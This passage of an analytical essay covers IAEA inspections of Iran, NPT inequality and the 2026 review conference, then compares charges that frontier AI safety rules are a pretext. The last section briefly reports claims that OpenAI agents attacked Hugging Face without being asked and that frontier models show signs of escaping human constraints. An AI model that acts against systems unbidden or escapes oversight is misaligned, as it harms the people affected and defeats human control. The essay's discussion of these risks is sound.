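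Iran's foreign ministry said Israel had used the resolution as its final pretext for war. Israel would probably have attacked without the vote, although the dates make the ministry's claim look plausible. The decision to attack came before the report. Netanyahu said he had given the order to prepare in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April. The Board voted at its regular June session, in the same week that Donald Trump's sixty-day deadline for the talks ran out.

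A government can still use a finding as cover for a decision it has already made, and this one made the attack easier to defend. The Board's resolution helped by reciting the conclusions against Iran at length while omitting the agency's statement that it had no credible indications of a current programme. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and during the war Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build one. By then, far more people had read the resolution, or headlines about it, than had read the report.

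The IAEA reported real violations, and governments with aims of their own used its report, though the two sides often argue as if only one of these claims could be true. Israel's fear of an Iranian bomb was surely real. Netanyahu also said during the war that it could lead to the fall of Iran's government, so his motives were probably mixed. Those motives don't make the finding false. The inspectors reached it because Iran had failed for six years to explain the uranium, not out of a wish for war.

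### Iran shuts the inspectors out

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in late June 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Grossi had repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but neither he nor the Board condemned Israel or the United States by name. In 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, the Board condemned the attack within days, and the Security Council did so unanimously. Iran can therefore point to a comparable case that the agency's members treated differently. The United States, which voted for the Council's resolution in 1981, was one of the attackers in 2025.

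Repeated attempts to restore inspections failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on practical steps for resuming them. Araghchi said the deal also addressed Iran's security concerns, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2025). Later that month UN sanctions on Iran returned because the 2015 nuclear deal that had suspended them had broken down. In November the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the enriched uranium. Iran then formally cancelled the September agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

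On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a longer war. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal in June, but Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that the two governments gave conflicting accounts of whether the deal would let inspectors in. Fighting continued on and off. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

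At that meeting, on 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, shows that this reply applies to only one of two disputes. The original finding, which concerned uranium at undeclared sites, came before the bombing. Iran is right that the attacks came first in the second dispute, over its refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

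It is harder to say whether the attacks excuse the refusal. Iran's ambassador to the agency told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible". According to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), Iran's official position is that normal inspections under continuing attack would be "irrational". The Western powers cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains, and the Board insists in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran cannot suspend its agreement on its own. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic settlement. If safety were Iran's only concern, a ceasefire would be enough. Iran also wants something in return for access, and its leaders may think they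 have little else to bargain with.

Those who bombed Iran justified the campaign as a way to stop an Iranian bomb, but it has left the world knowing less about the material for one. Before June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has not checked. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting.

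Uncommitted governments have not turned against the agency over this. The number of Board members voting against Iran rose from 19 in June 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 that September. The Board's membership changes each autumn, which may explain the first rise, but the membership was the same for both 2026 votes, so at least two governments moved towards the Western position. Russia and China have moved away from it. When the Board last reported Iran to the Security Council, in 2006, both voted in favour, and the Council then imposed sanctions. In 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Grossi went to the Council on 27 October to ask for access, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia or China could veto sanctions.

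Some Iranian politicians now question the treaty itself, which would turn a dispute over its application into one over its validity. In September lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026). The Chinese news site 环球网 (2026) reported that the head of parliament's national security committee said on 28 October that the legal preparations were complete if the country decided to leave. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of membership. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in the country's ruling circles. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave before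 without doing so, and the threat is useful in negotiations. But two wars in nine months have strengthened their argument, since membership did not protect Iran's declared sites.

### How much an inspecting body can control

An inspecting body can decide whom it employs, who pays them and where their information goes. UNMOVIC's rules show that these controls help, and the public evidence that the IAEA has served as cover for spies is much thinner than the evidence against UNSCOM. But an inspecting body cannot stop outsiders from listening in. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats while looking for grounds to replace him.

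An inspection agency can also check what governments tell it. The IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries within weeks of receiving them, and it took its own samples at Turquzabad. Refusing all outside intelligence would be a mistake, because Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years, and Iran's undeclared sites would probably have stayed unknown without it. Inspectors can protect themselves by showing which of their conclusions would stand if a tip turned out to be false. Iran's complaint about Marivan would carry less weight if the IAEA had done this.

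Careful wording helps less than one might hope. Blix told the Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, and Grossi wrote that he had no credible indications of a current programme. Both qualifications were accurate and easy to find, but the governments that wanted to act left them out. An agency could put the qualification at the top of its summary and publish the report at once, so that journalists need not rely on leaks. It could also name officials who misquote it and correct them the same day. ElBaradei came close to this in March 2003, when he told the Council that the Niger documents were not authentic. Cheney answered on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week.

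Holding back a damaging report because someone may misuse it would be worse than publishing it. Grossi could have delayed his assessment in 2025, but the Western members would have accused him of shielding Iran, with good reason, and nobody would have trusted his next clean report. The Board had more options than Grossi. It could have quoted the finding in Iran's favour, or stated that nothing in the resolution authorised force. That would not have stopped Israel from attacking, since Israel is not bound by the Board's wishes, but it would have made the resolution harder to use as a justification.

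Inspectors also cannot promise a reward for compliance. Only the Security Council could lift the sanctions on Iraq, and the United States could veto that. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iranian officials often cite the withdrawal, and it is one of their better arguments.

Since June 2025, the hardest problem has been that inspectors need the same information an attacker would. In June 2026 the Board asked Iran for complete inventories of its nuclear material and design information for its facilities. If Iran tells the agency where its enriched uranium is, Israel could learn where to bomb, either through a leak or by following inspectors' vehicles. The agency can keep files confidential, but it cannot protect a site from attack.

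Only the governments that might attack can offer that protection. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, including in years when they were close to war. The lists do not go to inspectors. Each country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so each gives up little by making the promise. Iran has no such deterrent, and neither the United States nor Israel has made it a comparable promise.

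## Unequal obligations in the nuclear order

Iranian politicians who want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can point to two wars, but they also draw on a much older complaint, that the treaty lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. This is a charge of gatekeeping, because the inequality is in the treaty's text. In May 2026, Iran's mission to the UN accused the United States of 56 years of non-compliance, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026).

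### What each side promised

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on its nuclear material. Two articles set out what these members get in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange the technology for it. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

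The promise not to build nuclear weapons is easier to check than the promise to disarm. Inspectors can find out whether a country has diverted its uranium, but nobody inspects the five nuclear-weapon states for progress on disarmament, and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them, but its opinion was not binding.

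The non-nuclear states also gave up their best means of pressure. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to choose between making it permanent and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Short fixed periods would have let the non-nuclear states press for disarmament each time one ran out. They agreed to make the treaty permanent in return for promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States and China have signed the test ban but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

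The five can point to a fall in the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

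### "Nuclear apartheid"

Neither India nor Pakistan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own tests two weeks later. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He asked why India's weapons would be dangerous if those of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty made the world safer, and why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He argued that most of the world was already under some nuclear power's protection, from Vancouver to Vladivostok and in Japan, South Korea and Australasia, while only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He wrote that India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

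This is a good argument against anyone who says that nuclear weapons are safe in five countries and reckless in a sixth. It does not show that a sixth arsenal would be safe, since all six might be dangerous. The argument also explains only part of India's decision. Singh writes at length about China, which had attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. India would have had the same reasons to fear China under an equal treaty.

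Some critics in the region thought that the argument about fairness was itself a pretext. The South Asian magazine Himal replied that India was militarily safer than it had been ten years earlier, and that the principled global arguments had nothing to do with the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a public "thirst for international recognition". Unfairness probably mattered most through this desire for recognition. A treaty that sorts countries into two classes makes nuclear weapons a mark of rank, which gives countries in the lower class a reason to want them apart from any military use.

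Singh still called for worldwide disarmament, but in the article's last part, headed "Join the Club", he declared India a nuclear-weapon state and said that this status was not for others to grant.

### Suppliers who made an exception

The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material or equipment to non-nuclear states without safeguards, so exporters need to agree on which items the rule covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does much of this work. Exporters formed it in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, for which India had used a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members decide by consensus what they will sell and on what conditions. Similar groups cover missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms. Developing countries often call these groups cartels, because the countries that already sell a technology decide who else may have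 it.

The word "cartel" fits some of the group's rules better than others. A commercial cartel restricts supply to raise prices, whereas nuclear exporters compete for reactor contracts and lose money when they refuse a customer. The complaint is stronger for the rules on uranium enrichment and on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. There is good reason to restrict both, since they can produce material for bombs, but the restrictions also keep customers dependent on buying fuel from countries that have the technology.

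In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that a non-nuclear state had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it could buy most nuclear goods. The NPT's members endorsed this condition in 1995. India, which the treaty classes as a non-nuclear state because it first tested a nuclear device after the treaty's cutoff date, would not accept the condition.

On 6 September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waived its nuclear trade rule for India. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had led calls for conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. India demanded a "clean" exemption. The holdouts settled for a text that referred to India's own promises, including its voluntary halt to testing,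 and provided for consultations if a member saw a problem. One diplomat said the decision met with "complete silence" in the room. Because the group works by consensus, a single member could stop it from cutting off trade even if India tested.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *Concerns as US-India Nuclear Deal Goes Through* (2008) reports that the exemption would give inspectors access to 14 of India's 22 existing or planned reactors by 2014. The other eight would stay closed to them, and India could keep making weapons. Pakistan complained that its rival was getting special privileges, and the group had no plans to offer Pakistan or Israel the same terms.

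This applied the rules selectively, in favour of a large market and a prospective American partner. It undercut the treaty's bargain more directly than the original inequality did, because India gained access to nuclear trade that other countries had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons. Yet no NPT member left in protest, and India stopped attacking the supplier groups and began joining them. In 2016 it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has led the opposition on the ground that India has not signed the NPT.

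### Two ways to object to inequality

China has taken the other side of the argument when the rules constrain its own trade. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technologies that also have military uses. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) describes this as China's first arms control proposal at the UN in thirty years. The resolution's 27 sponsors included Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, according to *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021). The text urged governments to promote cooperation on peaceful uses "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". In *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), China's government called such cooperation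 an inalienable right of all countries.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, over Western governments' objections that it would weaken export controls. The margin was clear, but the 78 votes in favour came from well under half of the UN's 193 members, and many developing countries abstained or did not vote. The resolution left the rules against weapons unchanged and asked governments to apply them in a way that blocks less trade, so the dispute is about how the rules are applied.

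The states behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons objected to having two classes of states at all. The UN disarmament office's *Treaty overview* traces the treaty to three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The treaty forbids every member to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for countries that tested early. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part.

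The treaty took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. In 2021 France announced on behalf of all five recognised nuclear powers that they would never sign it, according to a United Nations summary of the debate. They argued that the treaty ignored the security situation and lacked the highest standards of verification. China, one of the five, was asking for equal access to technology that autumn.

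The ban treaty's members held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They adopted their declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus is easier among states that have no nuclear weapons to give up. These governments resent the NPT's inequality as much as India did, but they responded by joining a second treaty that bars them from having nuclear weapons. Its preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone. They accept the norm against nuclear weapons and object to the exemption for the five recognized nuclear powers.

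### The conference of 2026

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The eleventh review conference ended without one on 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to adopt one.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight by removing whatever delegations would not accept. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists many of the cuts.

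| Subject | Who objected | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's nuclear programme | Iran refused to accept the reference; the United States insisted on it | One paragraph, still in brackets, stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons |
| American and Israeli attacks on Iran | The United States opposed a condemnation; Iran objected to its omission | General wording about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities |
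| Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, under Russian occupation | Russia | No mention of the plant |
| North Korea's weapons | Russia, according to Chatham House | No mention, to the annoyance of South Korea and Japan |
| Urgent disarmament negotiations | All five recognised nuclear powers | "Constructive dialogue" that might help later talks |
| The nuclear test ban | The United States | Support for the ban stayed in |

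Viet never put the draft to the conference. He told reporters that no single state had blocked consensus, and that he had seen there was no consensus and wanted to stay neutral. He called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" but said other parts of the text had also caused difficulties. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

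The US delegate said that Iran had held the members hostage. Iran's delegate said that the United States, Britain, France and the allies they protect were violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. China, which is rapidly enlarging its own arsenal, accused "one certain country" of exaggerating nuclear threats as "a pretext for investing trillions of dollars in nuclear modernization".

Outside analysts agree on the events but weigh them differently. Chatham House calls the Iran war the primary cause, but adds that without it something else might have been the breaking point. It regards the five powers' resistance on disarmament as a separate failure that the quarrel over Iran obscured. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments now treat the treaty's obligations as separable, demanding restraint from others while neglecting their own commitments.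 *Three Strikes* (2026), from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns against treating the failures as a collapse. It compares the conferences to the annual UN climate talks, which often produce weak agreements but keep governments in a common framework.

The record of past conferences supports Chatham House's explanation of why they fail over BASIC's. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over Ukraine. No non-nuclear state blocked agreement over disarmament in either year, and in 2026 most of them seem to have been ready to accept a draft that gave them very little. Chatham House also notes that members reached consensus in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. If broken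 promises on disarmament decided the outcome, the 1985 conference should have failed, but the two superpowers wanted an agreement that year.

BASIC is more persuasive about the text. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states would not restate the duty to negotiate that is already in Article VI. They also resisted the principle that making the treaty permanent did not give them a permanent right to nuclear weapons. These states are hollowing out a norm that was meant to bind them.

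The conference also shows a limit of procedural fairness. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reported that all members felt the process was "transparent and inclusive" and that everyone's views were heard. African governments apparently came to accept Gbagbo's removal in Côte d'Ivoire because they had been heard, but being heard cannot do as much for a government that objects to the rule's content.

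### Why the aggrieved stay

The NPT has kept almost all its members despite its unequal obligations, which suggests that unfairness does not necessarily destroy a norm. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) puts membership at 191, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. No other member has announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. Brazil condemned the treaty as discriminatory for decades, then joined in September 1998, four months after India's nuclear tests.

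When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it accused the IAEA of serving American hostility. But it had also been secretly pursuing nuclear weapons, so its departure is weak evidence of how law-abiding members react to unequal treatment.

Scheinman (2021) notes that there were about as many nuclear-armed states in 2021 as thirty years earlier, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 20 to 25 before long. Scholars attribute this limited spread to several factors besides a shared norm, including cooperation between the major powers and American protection of allies. Each of these factors also gives a government that resents the nonproliferation regime a reason to stay in it.

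The treaty's simplest benefit for non-nuclear states is security. Argentina has more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than from a British one, and the treaty's inspections reassure Argentina and Brazil that neither is building one. A non-nuclear state therefore gets much of the treaty's benefit from its neighbours' promises, which they have mostly kept, whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs.

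Security guarantees also reduce a country's incentive to build its own nuclear weapons, according to a finding by Bleek and Lorber (2014) that Gartzke and Kroenig cite in their introduction to a set of studies on nuclear policy. Germany, Japan and South Korea could build a bomb within a few years, but each has an American promise of protection. Such a country may accept the inequality because a state allowed to have nuclear weapons protects it. If it stopped trusting that promise, it could change its mind for reasons unrelated to fairness.

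Leaving the treaty is also risky. Analysts interviewed in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) say that Iran gains more from threatening to withdraw than it would from withdrawing. Other governments would probably take withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb, or at least the option of building one. They would have the three-month notice period to reassess Iran's intentions, and the risk of further military action could rise. Withdrawal could also complicate Russia's work on the Bushehr power plant.

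The number of members is poor evidence that they think the treaty is fair, because fear and self-interest would keep most of them in even if they no longer believed it was legitimate. The number is better evidence that few governments want a world with more nuclear powers. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) compares nonproliferation to drought prevention, because hardly anyone objects to either goal.

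### Withholding help without leaving

Perceived unfairness may do harm among members who stay. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) collects the arguments for and against the "linkage hypothesis", the idea that the nuclear powers' record on disarmament affects how well the world prevents the spread of nuclear weapons. It groups the arguments under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology.

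Existing nuclear arsenals could encourage proliferation directly, by prompting other countries to build their own. Indian leaders often cited China's arsenal. The effect could also be indirect, because governments that feel cheated on disarmament may decline to help enforce the rules against another country, which makes it easier for that country to get a bomb. Sceptics answer that countries seek the bomb because of regional rivals, so disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers is irrelevant. Some expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, since American cuts might frighten allies into building weapons of their own.

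Knopf concludes that commitment to disarmament tends to increase support for non-proliferation, though probably modestly. His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, identifies fairness as the strongest reason to expect a link. Non-nuclear states see themselves being asked to accept new obligations while the five nuclear-weapon states have not met their old ones. Some governments may resent this enough to withhold cooperation, even though they would be worse off if more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

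Knopf gives plausible reasons to link disarmament to support for non-proliferation, but does little to measure the link. American and Russian cuts since the Cold War brought no obvious rise in that support. Knopf replies that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about whether the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep their weapons for good. He may be right, but none of the five has ever convincingly shown that it intends to give them up, so nobody has seen how other governments would respond.

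The recent decline in arms control offers a partial test in the other direction. New START expired in February 2026, and that September more members of the IAEA's Board voted against Iran than in June 2025. If resentment over disarmament strongly reduced willingness to enforce the rules, fewer members would be expected to vote against Iran. But Iran had barred inspectors from its bombed sites between the two votes, which could have hidden a weaker effect of that resentment.

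The link is clearer when states are asked to accept new obligations. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has refused to sign it, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and a nuclear submarine project, so disarmament may not be its only reason. Unfairness has given some governments a reason, or at least a respectable excuse, to refuse the protocol, but most states, about 140, have brought it into force anyway.

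Efforts to make withdrawal harder have been less successful. After North Korea left the NPT, Western governments proposed that any state leaving the treaty should remain responsible for earlier violations and give up the nuclear equipment it had acquired as a member. Many non-aligned governments, few of which were considering leaving, objected that this would reinterpret the right to withdraw, which the treaty gives every member. Members have still not agreed on what should happen to the next state that withdraws.

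## Who calls frontier AI safety a pretext, and on what grounds

Governments that call the nuclear suppliers a cartel object to rules that have existed for decades. Frontier AI has no treaty or inspectorate, but people already call proposed safety rules a pretext. Chinese state media say the proposals are meant to keep China behind. Delegates from developing countries complain that a few states and companies decide what counts as safe. In the United States, some critics say the leading AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

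### China's complaint before and after Amodei's essay

In a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked governments to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). In the next sentence he urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security over that of others. Later, in a passage on helping the Global South build its own AI capacity, he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI".

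Xi named no country, but Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, points out that export controls and corporate blacklists were increasingly limiting access to advanced technology when Xi spoke. Xi accepted that AI needs safety rules but objected to what some governments do in the name of security, so the dispute was over how such rules are applied.

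The sharper accusation came two months later, in response to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic. On 12 September he called for *pacing*, meaning deliberately slowing or staging the development of more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call.

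Amodei's requests applied to different people. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the request about chips.

| Request | Purpose | Who would face the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Check that companies keep their safety commitments | Anthropic at once; other frontier companies if governments require it |
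| Common standards and limits on the speed of progress | Give safety work time to catch up | Companies in democratic countries |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, if they can verify compliance | Make pacing global | Every country that takes part |
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China; action against smuggling and remote access to data centres | Preserve the democracies' lead | China |

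The chip restrictions follow from the rest of the argument. Amodei holds that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because China will overtake them if they slow down more. A bigger lead therefore gives them more time to spend on safety. But he would want to keep China behind even if its AI were perfectly safe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects that avoided the risks of misalignment would still be able "to militarily dominate democracies".

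Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China. The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid that is often blunter than the diplomats, made a full pretext charge. Its editorial conceded that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

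Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, gave the same newspaper a more careful version of the criticism. He said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He also said that Washington's preoccupation with containing China was pushing safety aside. This second complaint, that the Americans care too little about AI risk, is almost the reverse of the editorial's. The newspaper chose whom to quote, so these remarks are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general.

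Xin had grounds for the phrase "lock in". In a paper on how American and Chinese AI might compare in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by acting against chip smuggling and the copying of American models. It added that such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

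But a pretext hides the real aim, and Amodei openly stated that he wanted both safer AI and a weaker China. "Mixed motives" describes this better than "cover". The charge also fits the American government poorly, because it had not adopted the plan. The day after the essay appeared, Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If pacing were an American scheme to contain China, the president would have had reason to support it.

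Some Western commentators criticised the essay from the opposite side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that Trump's instinct was right. Others came close to Beijing's view. The journalist Alex Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities make up the lead or how it would turn into military domination. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act.

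### Beijing's own warnings

Chinese leaders probably don't think the dangers are invented, since they are warning their own officials about them. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one was the threat to China's political regime. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

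Within about a week of the essay, China also released the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. Its subjects include autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves, according to The News International. Amodei had written about all three. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

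China went further in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The author warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that its author does not call for slowing down.

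The same author accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a tool, imposing round after round of export controls, and bypassing the UN to form club-like "small circles" that shut out the Global South. The author blames this conduct for the failure of cooperation on safety, arguing that the great powers trust each other less and less and so make little progress on military AI or on assessing risks together.

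A sincere government could hold both views. Iran's position on inspections was partly similar, since it complained of abuse but formally accepted that safeguards should exist. But China's warnings do not show that it would accept a limit on its own models. They also mix risks that worry everyone with risks to the Communist Party's rule. Foreign critics could easily call a Chinese safety rule a pretext for censorship, and they would be right about some rules.

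### Who decides what counts as safe?

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The secretary-general, António Guterres, argued that AI would be safer everywhere if countries agreed on common tests, measures of risk and rules about who is responsible. Many delegates from the Global South questioned who would write them. According to a summary by Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards, a South African speaker wanted frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, the evidence about its risks is concentrated too.

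The Costa Rican point may be the most important of the three for a safety rule, because most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves. If a company or an American agency tells them that a model is too dangerous to release, or that a cheaper Chinese one is unsafe, they have to take its word. Governments listening to the American case against Iraq in 2003 could at least compare it with Hans Blix's inspection reports. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence, but it has no inspectors.

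The *Qiushi* author also argues that most developing countries are left to adapt to rules that others write, because a few developed countries dominate the industry. The author cites World Bank figures showing that these countries hold 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture capital. The figures support the complaint, but they also show how unusual China's position is. China's models must fall within the remaining 13 percent, which leaves very little for the other countries it speaks for.

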